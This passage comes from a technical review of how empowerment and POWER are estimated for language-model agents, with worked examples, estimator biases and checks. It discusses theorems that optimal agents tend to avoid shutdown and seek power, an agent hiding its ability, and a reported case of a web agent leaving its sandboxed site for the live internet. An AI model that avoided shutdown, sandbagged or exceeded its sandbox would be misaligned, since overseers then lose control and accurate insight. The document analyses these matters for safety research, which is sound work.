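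Using the score as an alarm would require knowing how logins compare with the agent's other actions, but the experiment compares valid login entries only with invalid ones. In the ordinary administration tasks, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits over all its actions, which is higher than the average for a valid login entry. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different set-ups, but it gives no sign that logins would stand out from routine clicks.

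The definition also limits how much a routine success can score. Suppose an agent enters the right password three times out of four and gets in, and is otherwise locked out for good. The right password scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits. The wrong one scores log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits, because it leads to an equally distinct future and happens less often. Wrong passwords scored low in the experiment, probably because the agent could try again, so a failure hardly changed what came next. An agent that logged in every time would score zero for doing so, although it would have gained the most access.

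### Newer models and the missing maximum

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the three in the WebArena table completed more than 18% of the tasks on any site. There appear to be no published empowerment estimates for a language model released in 2026. The relation between effective empowerment and reward may differ for agents that usually succeed. *Active Inference* (2026) points out that optimising an objective narrows an agent's range of actions and so reduces its empowerment, which means a strong agent could score below a weaker one that acts less consistently.

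Estimating the maximum would avoid this problem, since the maximum doesn't depend on what the agent prefers. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from recorded data alone. The method learns a fixed number of skills. One set of networks predicts where each skill would lead by chaining single recorded steps. If one run goes from page 1 to page 2 and another from page 2 to page 3, the networks can evaluate a skill that goes from page 1 to page 3, although no run did. The method then adjusts the skills to make their destinations easier to tell apart, while a penalty keeps their actions close to those in the data.

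Garg and colleagues compared this method with other estimators, including a version of EELMA adapted to continuous actions, and report that none of the others worked well on recorded data. Their tests use simulated environments with continuous actions. The method assumes that a small change to an action is meaningful, so it can't be applied directly to clicks or text. If someone adapted it, the gap between maximum empowerment and an agent's effective empowerment would measure how much more a better agent could do with the same access.

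Ji and colleagues also estimate the maximum, and train a second policy to seek out states where it is high. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, their agents learned to gather resources, make tools and build shelters at night without any task reward. The researchers measured only the agent's control over its inventory, because otherwise it could also raise its score by controlling how hungry or injured it was. They have not tried the method on language models.

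### Estimating a person's empowerment from predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to the person using a language model. Its example is a programming assistant that suggests code completions. Such assistants often suggest a long block that starts out correct but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

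Their method, Empower, prepares training data from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to calculate how likely the actual continuation was. It then keeps the longest stretch for which

−log₂ (probability of the stretch) < η

and trains the assistant to produce that stretch and no more. Suppose the next four tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, and all four have 0.28. With η = 0.32, which requires a probability above 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

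Entropy is connected to empowerment because the information that a person's next piece of text carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of that text. If a language model assigns the text a high probability, the entropy is probably low, so the person loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. This method takes much less compute than EELMA because it doesn't require training a separate network to compare futures. But the entropy estimate uses a single sample, and a likely text can occur even when the entropy is high.

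A low value is more informative than a high one, because a high value can come from a choice that doesn't matter. A programmer may be equally likely to call a variable "total", "result" or "answer", which gives 1.6 bits of entropy although nothing depends on the choice. In the paper's formal model, the state is the full text of the program, including every name the person typed, so the 1.6 bits count as control over the future. In the previous section, a log of clicks made buttons that do nothing seem to give control for the same reason. Empower therefore stops at an arbitrary choice of name just as it does at an important design decision.

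Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with a second language model acting as the programmer. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to 10 tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems solved, with standard errors of one to two percentage points. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

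| Assistant | Gemma 3 27B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama 3.3 70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six comparisons, although one of the differences is within the margin of error. The tables include no run in which the programmer worked alone, so they don't show whether Empower is better than no assistant. With Llama as the programmer, suggestions from untrained assistants limited to 10 tokens were accepted more often than Empower's, but fewer problems were solved, so a high acceptance rate is a poor sign of useful help.

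The user study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order, without knowing which was which. Both assistants were based on Llama 3.1 8B. One used Empower, and the other was the untrained model with suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
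| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The participants' 14-to-4 preference has a one-sided p-value of 0.015. The difference in relevance could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The paper reports p = 0.0002 for the acceptance rates, which is about what you get by treating every suggestion as independent. Doing so overstates the evidence, because all the suggestions went to the same 18 people.

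Participants accepted a higher proportion of Empower's suggestions but fewer overall, about 17 per participant compared with 21 for the other assistant, because Empower made fewer suggestions. They also deleted less text after accepting a suggestion from Empower, but its suggestions were only about half as long. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from the other assistant.

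People may therefore have preferred Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. Finding out whether stopping at uncertain points matters would require comparing Empower with an assistant whose suggestions were equally short and infrequent but stopped at random points. The threshold in the study was also looser than in the simulations. At η = 4, a suggestion can have a probability as low as 1 in 16, so the assistant can make three choices as uncertain as a coin toss before it hands control back to the programmer.

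## Errors that inflate or hide measured control

Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, and most falsely high estimates come from an error in the second:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Pure noise raises the entropy of outcomes given the agent's actions by at least as much as it raises the total entropy of outcomes, so it can lower the true mutual information but never raise it. Noise inflates an estimate only when the estimator includes it in the total entropy but misses part of it in the conditional entropy.

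Neuroscientists know this problem well from measuring how much a neuron's response reveals about a stimulus. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009) use the same two terms in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* and call the second "noise entropy". What neuroscientists have learned also applies to agents, with actions in place of stimuli and outcomes in place of responses.

### Models that leave out the noise

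In state C of the running example, which has four actions that are each 70% reliable, the true information is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. If a learned model predicts only the most likely outcome of each action, the four actions still have four different predicted outcomes, so the first term stays at 2 bits, but the second falls to zero. The estimate is 2 bits, the same as for a page whose links never fail. A language model that simulates a website and always returns the most likely next page would cause this error, because the simulated server would never fail.

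Milder overconfidence also matters. If the model gives the intended outcome a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, the noise entropy calculated from its own probabilities is 0.63 bits and the estimate is 1.37 bits. If the noise term is instead the model's log loss on real outcomes, it is 1.58 bits and the estimate is 0.42 bits, which is too low. The same model can therefore lead to an overestimate or an underestimate of control, depending on whether the calculation uses simulated or real outcomes.

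Zhao and colleagues describe their linear-Gaussian estimator as unbiased, unlike variational lower bounds. The estimator is unbiased only if the real noise matches the fixed level their formula assumes. Suppose a channel has a squared gain of 4 and the agent acts with strength 1. The capacity is 1.16 bits if the noise variance is 1 and 0.5 bits if it is 4. A method that always assumes a variance of 1 returns 1.16 bits in both cases.

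Kumar's method for Montezuma's Revenge is vulnerable to a different model error, because its network can also succeed by distinguishing real outcomes from those generated by the learned forward model. With ideal training, the estimate is the true information plus the KL divergence between the real and modelled outcomes. In state B, a model that gives the four outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would add 0.62 bits to a true value of zero.

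### Small samples

Counting real outcomes avoids model error, but a finite sample usually looks less varied than its source. If an action has |S| possible outcomes and one has N samples, the plug-in estimate of the entropy is too low by about (|S| − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. This affects H(S′ | A) more than H(S′), because the samples for each action are only a fraction of the total. With |A| actions, the estimated information is too high by about

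(|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Suppose an agent tries five actions 200 times each, and every action leads to one of the same 50 outcomes at random. The estimate of H(S′) uses all 1,000 samples and is 0.035 bits too low. The estimate of H(S′ | A) uses only 200 samples per action and is 0.177 bits too low. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.14 bits of measured control, although the actions have no effect on the outcome.

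*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with two simulated neurons. Each neuron fires one to four times at random, regardless of which of two stimuli appears. The pair has 16 possible responses, so the formula predicts about 0.11 bits of false information from 100 samples and 0.01 bits from 1,000. Over 5,000 repetitions, the estimates clustered above the true value of zero. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the error is largest when the true information is low, because more outcomes are then possible after each stimulus.

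The estimate can therefore be most inflated for the agent with the least control, which can reverse a ranking. After 1,000 samples, an agent with five actions and 0.25 bits of real control over six outcomes would score about 0.26 bits, while an agent with no control over 100 random outcomes would score about 0.3 bits.

Describing the outcome more finely also makes the error worse. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, a study of the mouse auditory system, found that estimates rose with the number of response classes even for artificial data unrelated to the stimuli. Treating every unique string as its own state is the extreme case.

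The formula also gives the number of samples needed to limit the error. Keeping it below 0.01 bits takes about 14,000 samples with five actions and 50 outcomes, and about 173,000 with 50 links and 50 outcomes. At two seconds a click, collecting the larger sample would take about four days.

The same bias may affect Song and colleagues' comparison of effective and maximum empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi. They estimated the maximum by sampling future states, counting them, and running Blahut–Arimoto on the resulting frequencies. The algorithm favours actions whose sampled outcomes happen to look distinctive, which adds to the upward error. Going from three disks to five raises the number of configurations from 27 to 243, which increases the error unless the number of samples also rises. Part of the reported fall in effective empowerment relative to the maximum could therefore be an artefact.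 The paper doesn't give the number of sampled futures, so one can't tell how large that part is.

### Luck that counts as choice

Variational Intrinsic Control, the skill-learning method introduced earlier, also has a version with no list of skills. In this version, an "option" is the full sequence of actions and states up to the final state, so a fixed number of skills no longer limits the measured control. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that this version's reward departs from its stated objective when the environment is random.

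The objective is the mutual information between the option and the final state. Each step contributes two logarithms:

log [p(a | past, final) / p(a | past)] + log [p(s′ | past, a, final) / p(s′ | past, a)]

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state and "final" is the final state. The first logarithm measures how much information the final state gives about the agent's choice, and the second measures how much it gives about the chance event that followed. The second is always zero in a deterministic environment, and the original reward leaves it out. Kwon restored it with two methods. One method learns the transition probabilities directly, which requires knowing how many states exist. The other blurs the states slightly and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the result.

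In deterministic test worlds, the original and both corrected versions reached the maximum. When moves could fail, the original reached a less varied set of final states. In a grid with 35 rooms, where each move had a 30% chance of leaving the agent in place, the original didn't reach the far rooms, while the mixture version reached every room. Kwon then added task rewards of 100 for one special room and 1 for each of the others. The mixture version learned to head for the special room and to enter the nearest ordinary room if failed moves made the special one unreachable. The original learned a suboptimal strategy.

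These results are good evidence that the correction helps an agent explore, but the corrected quantity is a poor measure of control. The option includes everything that happened, so it determines the final state, and the noise entropy is zero by definition. That leaves only the entropy of the final states, which Kwon reports as empowerment in the experiments. An agent in state B would score 2 bits for being sent somewhere at random.

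In state C, if the agent uses the four actions equally, the first logarithm averages 0.64 bits, the true information between action and outcome. The second averages 1.36 bits, the noise entropy. One of Kwon's test worlds has the same reliabilities as state C, 0.7 for the intended move and 0.1 for each of the others. To measure control over a single step there, one should report the average of the original reward, without the correction.

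### Influence on things that don't matter

An estimate can also be accurate and still mislead. Song and colleagues found two such cases with EELMA.

Invalid tool calls can inflate measured control, which is how Song and colleagues explain the reversed ranking on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the three Qwen2.5 models passed only 3% to 7% of the 115 tasks. They say the smaller models invented many different invalid calls and received many different error messages in reply. Suppose a tool returns a different error message for each of 16 kinds of faulty request. An agent that makes all 16 mistakes equally often has 4 bits of influence over the text it reads next, even though it never changes an order, while an agent that always makes the one correct call has none.

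Small samples could also explain the reversal. If each model attempted each task once, the estimator had only 115 runs per model to learn from. Varied calls and replies increase the numbers of actions and outcomes, and a network with little data can memorise which call preceded which reply. The published results don't separate this explanation from the first.

The second case comes from WebArena, where agents are supposed to stay on a working copy of Reddit. Qwen2.5-32B left the copy in 43 of 106 runs (40.6%). It visited the real Reddit 130 times, blank pages 49 times and Reddit's help site 41 times. The other models left less than half as often. Qwen completed few tasks, but its effective empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3.

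Song and colleagues write in one place that the outside pages artificially inflate the estimate, but elsewhere they call this case "genuine but task-irrelevant control". The second description fits the definition better, because an agent that types an address does determine which page it sees. The outside pages contaminate a comparison of how well agents use the copy of Reddit, but if the aim is to check whether agents stay within their limits, an agent that reaches the open internet is an important finding, even if it got there by confusing the copy with the original. The average in bits doesn't distinguish a blank page from a live website, so the evaluator still needs a list of where the agent went.

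Treating all error messages as one state and all outside pages as another would remove both effects, but one reason to use a measure without goals was to avoid such decisions. Song and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation with the example of a job seeker, for whom one strong offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

### Errors that hide control

As covered earlier, estimates can be too low because a weak decoder misses some of the agent's influence or because a contrastive score can't exceed log₂ K. An underestimate can still support a claim that an agent has at least a certain amount of control, but it seriously weakens a claim that the agent has little.

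Actions that an agent rarely or never takes are harder to deal with. Suppose a page has one button that deletes an account and others that all lead back to the same page. If an agent presses the delete button on average once in 1,000 visits, its effective empowerment is 0.011 bits. Pressing it half the time would give 1 bit. In a sample of 1,000 visits, there is a 37% chance that the agent never presses the button, which would make the estimate zero.

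This is correct for effective empowerment, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what the agent could do. GPT-4o-mini never managed to log in to the shop's administration pages, so its runs don't show what it could have done there.

An agent can also have effects that it never observes. Song and colleagues note that empowerment doesn't capture an agent's indirect effects on other agents' beliefs and decisions. If the agent's message changes a customer's mind but the customer's later behaviour never appears on a page the agent reads, the estimate omits the effect.

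### Checks that tell these cases apart

The simplest check is to shuffle the recorded actions among visits to the same state and repeat the whole estimation, including any training. Shuffling breaks the link between actions and outcomes, so the true information is zero. What the estimator returns depends on the cause of the original value:

| Cause of a high estimate | Result with shuffled actions |
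|---|---|
| Small sample | Nearly the same false information |
| Model of state C that predicts only the likeliest outcome | About 1.3 bits on average, because chance decides which outcome looks likeliest |
| Kwon's measure in state B | Still 2 bits, because the measure ignores which action the agent took |
| Varied error messages that the calls really caused | About zero, if the sample is large enough |

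An estimate well above zero on shuffled data points to an estimation error. If the estimate falls to zero, that suggests the actions carried information, though that information may not matter for the task.

Neuroscientists use this check routinely. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* repeated the shuffle 100 times for each cell and counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded all the shuffled ones. It also subtracted the average shuffled value as an estimate of the bias.

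But subtracting the shuffled estimate can also remove real control. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* describes this correction as slightly too strong when the true information is high. With few samples per action, it can be far too strong. Suppose a page has 50 working links to different pages, and an agent clicks each one 20 times. The plug-in estimate is correct at 5.6 bits. Shuffling scatters each link's 20 results over many pages, which gives 1.7 bits of false information. Subtracting that leaves only about 4 bits. Using the shuffled values as a threshold avoids the problem.

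On a live website, the same page may never recur, so there is nothing to shuffle. One can instead give the agent the same prompt again, record the action it chooses without executing it, and use that action in the estimate. This also tests whether actions predict the future without influencing it, which ordinary shuffling can't isolate. Suppose an agent sometimes has the goal of finding a printer and sometimes a camera. It types the product into a search box that doesn't work, then finds the right page through a menu. The typed word has no effect, but it predicts the later page perfectly because it reveals the goal. Shuffling actions between runs removes this information, but the unexecuted actions keep it. Since they can't affect what happens next, any information they carry about the future must be prediction without influence.

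A random agent avoids the problem because it has no goal to reveal. It also tries actions that a competent agent neglects. In the retail tasks, a program that sent random tool calls would show how many bits error messages alone can contribute. A high score for the random agent would show that the measure doesn't track competence in that environment. It would not by itself prove an error, since varied actions really can carry more information than competent ones.

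An experimenter who can save and restore a site's state can measure the noise entropy directly by repeating one action from the same point. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* reports 50 to 200 presentations of each stimulus. It identifies the ratio of repeats per stimulus to possible responses as the crucial figure for correcting the bias. The median ratio was 18.75, so an action with 50 possible outcomes would need about 940 repeats to match it.

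Testing an estimator on runs it didn't train on exposes memorisation. Song and colleagues mention test runs when they compare EELMA with simpler statistics, but they describe the estimate itself as an average over all samples. Memorisation may therefore contribute to their figures.

Finally, one can add a known amount of noise and check whether the estimate falls by the right amount. If a program replaces 20% of the actions in state A with random ones, the agent gets the wrong outcome 10% of the time, and its information should fall from 1 bit to 0.53. An estimator that still returns 1 bit is leaving out the noise. Kwon used known failure rates but measured only the variety of final states. Levy and colleagues added random room changes and image backgrounds, which tests whether a method ignores distractions but not whether its value in bits is right. *Bias-free estimation of information content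 in temporally sparse neuronal activity* comes closer to a full calibration because it simulated neurons whose true information was known. The uncorrected estimates were too high, and the excess shrank as the sample grew.

For text, McAllester and Stratos ran a version of the shuffle test on translations and news articles and got the slightly negative results described earlier. Song and colleagues reworded observations, trained EELMA with three random seeds and repeated the estimate with half the data. The last two checks show that the estimates are stable, but neither would detect an error that affects every training run in the same way. Song and colleagues report no test with shuffled actions or a random agent. Training EELMA takes about four hours on one processor, so a single shuffled run on the recorded retail tool calls would be a quick way to start distinguishing between the two explanations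 for the reversed ranking.

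## Which theoretical guarantees survive the approximations

A theorem about POWER or empowerment holds for the exact quantity under specific assumptions. Applying it to an estimate requires knowing whether the estimate is close enough to the exact value for the conclusion to carry over, and whether the agent and environment meet the assumptions.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The main theorems about POWER, by Turner and colleagues, rest on a counting argument. Suppose a page has two links. The first leads permanently to outcome x, and the second leads to a page where the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes, y and z. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 to the three outcomes. In four of them, y or z gets the largest reward, so a patient agent should take the second link. The numbers don't matter as long as they differ, because whenever a reward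 function favours x, swapping the rewards of x and y gives one that favours the second link. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means a majority of the permutations of any one reward function.

The general version compares visit distributions, which record how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. One action offers at least as many options as another if its possible visit distributions include a copy of the other's, with the labels of some pairs of states swapped. The action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent can't reach the states in question by a third action. It also leads to at least as much POWER under most reward distributions, provided the agent can't return after taking the action with fewer options.

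For an agent that maximises average reward over unlimited time, only the long-run patterns of visits have to match. Shutdown is a single permanent state, and most environments have many others, so the agent tends to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's score.

If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall reward distribution unchanged, so a result that holds for most permutations holds for all of them. The state with more options therefore has at least as much POWER as the state with fewer. An estimate of POWER from sampled rewards should reproduce this ranking, up to sampling error.

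However, the action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one. Suppose a slow route leads to a page with three permanent outcomes, and a quick route to a page with only two of them. If only the outcomes carry reward, POWER for a patient agent is 0.75 on the first page and 0.667 on the second. But the slow route is best only if the outcome missing from the second page has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues prove the general point with an example with the same figures.

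### Applying the conditions to a website

The theorems assume a finite MDP whose state the agent can fully observe. Websites also tend to break the theorems' conditions on routes, because a navigation menu gives several ways to reach the same page and a back button lets the agent return after following a link that leads to fewer options. The theorems are a better fit for irreversible steps, such as closing an account.

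If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWERs differ by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01. The standard error with 2,500 sampled goals can be just as large, so sampling may fail to rank two pages that link to each other. An estimate that puts them far apart must be wrong.

The theorems also require an exact copy, which is a strict condition. In the running example, neither state A (two certain outcomes) nor state C (four outcomes, 70% reliable) contains a copy of the other, so the theorems don't rank them. No theorem of this kind could, because C has more POWER when good outcomes are rare and A has more when they are common. If C's actions never failed, C would contain a copy of A and the theorems would rank the two. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the condition hard to satisfy.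 The definition of the state also matters, because a state that includes a complete log of clicks can give every page equally many options.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner's thesis slightly relaxes the assumption of optimality. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its value in reward per step is at most ε below the best possible value. If an agent has an ε-optimal policy for every reward function, its POWER in each state is within ε of the optimal POWER. A strict ranking of two states therefore stays the same if ε is smaller than the gap between their optimal POWER values. For A and C, ε must be below 0.013.

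The proof depends only on the average shortfall across goals, so failing one goal among many barely weakens the guarantee. But none of the three OpenAI models in the WebArena results completed more than 18% of the tasks on any site. If every task was possible and a success is worth 1, the average shortfall was at least 0.82. When ε equals the full range of rewards, every policy is ε-optimal and the guarantee is empty. Turner himself writes that these results don't seem "very practically interesting".

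A larger shortfall can reverse a ranking. In an example by Turner and colleagues, going left leads to a state with two outcomes that are easy to choose between. Going right leads to a state with three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and the number of available actions has ten billion digits. With uniform rewards, POWER for a patient agent is 0.667 on the left and 0.75 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can achieve 0.667 on the left but only 0.5 on the right. A login form poses the same problem for an agent that doesn't know the password.

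Turner's work with Prasad Tadepalli (2022), which forms a chapter of the thesis, does not assume optimality. It requires only that a decision-making procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The parameter might be the reward function used in training or, for a language model agent, the instruction in its prompt. Suppose that whenever a setting sends the agent to x rather than to y or z, swapping x and y in that setting sends it to y or z instead. Then, of the settings that favour one side or the other, at least half favour y or z. If there are n separate ways to make such a swap, the share is at least n/(n + 1), so this minimum rises with the number of options.

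This assumption is much easier to meet than optimality, since an agent that can't be redirected by instructions is of little use. It still requires some competence. Turner notes that if an agent can't leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards outside that room can never influence what it learns. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini failed to log in to the shop's administration pages in all 182 runs, so different instructions probably would not have gotten it to any page behind the login.

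### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that such theorems provide little support for the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help with many goals, and an agent that does pursue it may still reject some ways of getting it. Thorstad would find money useful, for instance, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

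Thorstad also objects to counting permutations. Suppose an agent could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but this gives no reason to expect a moderately moral agent to harm her. Expectations about an agent's behaviour should depend on which goals designers will actually produce, and the theorems assume almost nothing about that. He adds that attaching rewards directly to states is too crude a model for a system supposedly clever enough to take over the world.

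Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, but they add that finding a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings in training would give an agent different internal goals and so make it retargetable. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument. He seems right, although experiments on trained agents could test the speculation.

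His most technical objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, for example) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that designers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply instead that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, but then counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do.

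The nine layouts of one article caused the same difficulty for estimates of POWER. Turner's feature-based rewards partly solve this, because they give sheep-counting states with the same features the same value. The thesis shows that the counting argument also applies to features when swapping states corresponds to swapping features. But someone has to choose the features, so the result no longer follows from the environment alone.

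These objections concern what agents will do. POWER can still measure what an agent could achieve, but a high estimate isn't evidence that the agent will try to use that power.

### A bound that links effective empowerment to reward

The theorems about POWER carry over to exact empowerment in one special case, where nothing is random and every outcome is permanent. In that case, more empowerment means more options. But empowerment alone guarantees nothing about reward. In the earlier example, the person with seven useless switches had high empowerment but couldn't attain any goal. Heitzig and Potham's inequality between individual power and empowerment holds only under restrictive conditions, including a fully rational person and a single choice.

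Myers and colleagues derive a link between *effective* empowerment and reward in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Song and colleagues cite it as the theoretical basis for EELMA and restate it as

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the discounted sum, over a run, of the information in nats that each action carries about the future state. J is the discounted reward averaged over goals, plus 1/β times the discounted entropy of the agent's actions. β measures how reliably the agent prefers better plans, and e is about 2.718. The bound allows an agent with little effective empowerment to have any amount of reward. It also doesn't imply that an agent with more effective empowerment than another earns more reward.

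The proof needs four assumptions, and a web agent fits none of them well.

The guarantee requires that, after shifting and rescaling, the rewards be uniformly distributed over all ways of dividing a fixed total among the states. On a site with 1,000 states, the best state then gets only about 0.75% of the total on average. A typical web task instead puts all the reward on the few states in which the task is complete.

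As printed, the reachability assumption requires only that the agent can reach every state from the start. But the proof also needs the distant future not to depend on the present state, and an irreversible action violates that. Suppose an agent in state A clicks almost at random, and its click determines which of two permanent outcomes follows. The click then carries nearly 1 bit about the future but almost no information about the agent's goal. The proof's first step fails here because it requires the click to reveal at least as much about the goal as about the future.

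*Boltzmann rationality* requires the probability of a sequence of actions to be proportional to exp(β × expected reward), so equally good plans are equally likely and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. A language model may violate this by nearly always clicking the first of two equivalent links, or by repeating a call that the tool rejects, however much reward that loses.

The theorem concerns the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, when the future state lies arbitrarily far ahead. The successful WebArena runs averaged about 14 to 22 steps, which is too short for the agent to settle into long-run behavior.

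In the limit, E measures prediction without influence, as with the product name typed into a broken search box. Under the theorem's assumptions, the present action no longer influences the state far enough ahead, but it still predicts the state because it hints at the agent's goal, and the goal determines where the agent will spend its time. The first step of the proof uses this connection.

Even if an agent met all four assumptions, the entropy in J would weaken the guarantee. If H is the discounted total of that entropy, the bound becomes

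β × (task reward) ≥ e√E − H

On pages with 50 links and γ = 0.99, single clicks can carry at most 391 nats in total, so e√E is at most 54. If each click keeps more than 0.54 nats (0.78 bits) of randomness, H exceeds 54 and the bound doesn't guarantee any positive reward. This threshold is below the randomness of a fair coin toss between two links, and it falls as γ approaches 1 because H grows faster than √E.

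The lemmas in the proof concern whole sequences of actions, while EELMA measures single actions. The bound still holds, because one action can't carry more information than the sequence it belongs to, but it is looser. EELMA can also overestimate the true value, which would make the guarantee too strong. The case for using effective empowerment as a sign of competence therefore rests on the measured correlations with reward, not on this theorem.

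### Unused options and missing skill

Effective empowerment never exceeds the channel capacity for the same starting state, actions, horizon and later behaviour. A low score, such as 0 bits on a page with 16 buttons, can therefore have several causes.

- On the first agent's page, all the buttons lead to the same place.
- The second agent's page has 16 working links, but the agent writes every command in the wrong format and the browser rejects it.
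- The third agent has the same working links and always opens the settings page because that suits its goal.

The capacity is 0 bits in the first case and 4 bits in the other two. We can't tell a lack of skill from a lack of interest using recorded runs, but we might be able to by giving the agents instructions. If the second and third agents were both asked to open each of the 16 pages in turn, the third would succeed and the second would fail. An agent that refused or hid its ability would still look unskilled. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has little power.

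As in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the capacity lies between the average and the highest score of the available actions. In state A, an agent that takes the first link nine times in ten has an average score, or effective empowerment, of 0.47 bits. The link it rarely takes has the highest score, log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, and the capacity is 1 bit. Myers and colleagues equate mutual information with the highest score, but the two are equal only when the agent chooses its actions with the probabilities that achieve the capacity. The upper bound requires accurate scores for all available actions, including those the agent never takes.

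The comparison fails if later behaviour differs. Suppose an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms, and it then stays there. The move carries 1 bit of information about the distant future. If the agent instead wandered randomly between the rooms, the move would soon carry almost no information, however the agent chose it. Song and colleagues describe estimating the maximum in the Tower of Hanoi by sampling further moves after each first action, but they don't say that these moves followed the agent's policy. If the moves were random, the result isn't a true ceiling for an agent that acts with a purpose.

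### Single clicks and sequences of clicks

The choice between single actions and sequences can reverse a ranking. Suppose page X has four links, each to a different article with no further links. Page Y has two links, each to a category page that links to four articles of its own.

| | Page X | Page Y |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over one click | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Information that the first click carries about the page after two steps | 2 bits | 1 bit |
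| Empowerment over sequences of two clicks | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| POWER, if category pages have no reward | 0.8 | 0.889γ |

The first two rows assume that the agent uses all links equally. Looking further ahead doesn't help the single-click measure, because the first click on Y still determines only which half of the articles the agent can reach. Measuring whole sequences puts Y ahead. POWER also puts Y ahead if γ is above 0.9, but it puts X ahead if γ is below 0.9.

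EELMA scores single actions but averages the scores over all the states an agent visits. Over two steps, an agent that starts on X averages 1 bit, because nothing it does in an article has any effect. An agent that starts on Y averages 1.5 bits, because its second click carries 2 bits. The average therefore corrects the ranking given by the starting pages' scores alone. This matters for spotting important moments such as a login, since an action can have a low score itself but make many later choices possible.

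A very long horizon can also hide differences in POWER between pages, except those that result from actions the agent can't undo. If the agent can undo everything, its first click eventually makes no difference to where it is, so all pages have nearly the same POWER.

### What each estimate keeps

In the table, "theorems" means the results by Turner and colleagues on keeping options open. All the entries assume a suitable definition of the state.

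| Estimate | Units | Ordering of states | Direction of error | Link to reward | Link to the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER from sampled rewards, exact solver | Reward per step | Kept with enough draws | Either, shrinking with more draws | Kept for the chosen goals | Kept up to sampling error |
| POWER from sampled rewards, trained agent | Reward per step | Can change where the agent is weak | Usually too low | Kept for that agent | Kept only if the shortfall is smaller than the gap |
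| Value under one learned reward | Arbitrary | Lost | Either | Kept for that reward only | Lost |
| Graded count of reachable states | Weighted number of states | Can change where the search misses routes | Usually too low | Kept for goals of reaching one state | Partly kept, for permanent outcomes without chance |
| Linear-Gaussian empowerment | Bits, if the noise level is right | Kept where effects are nearly linear | Either | None | Lost |
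| Decoder bound on new data | Bits | Can change where the decoder is weak | Too low, apart from sampling error | None | Lost |
| InfoNCE with K candidates from one state | Bits, up to log₂ K | Lost near the ceiling | Too low on average | None | Lost |
| EELMA | Bits, with an unknown shift | Not guaranteed | Either | Correlation in some tests | Lost |

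## Checking estimates against exact values and human judgments

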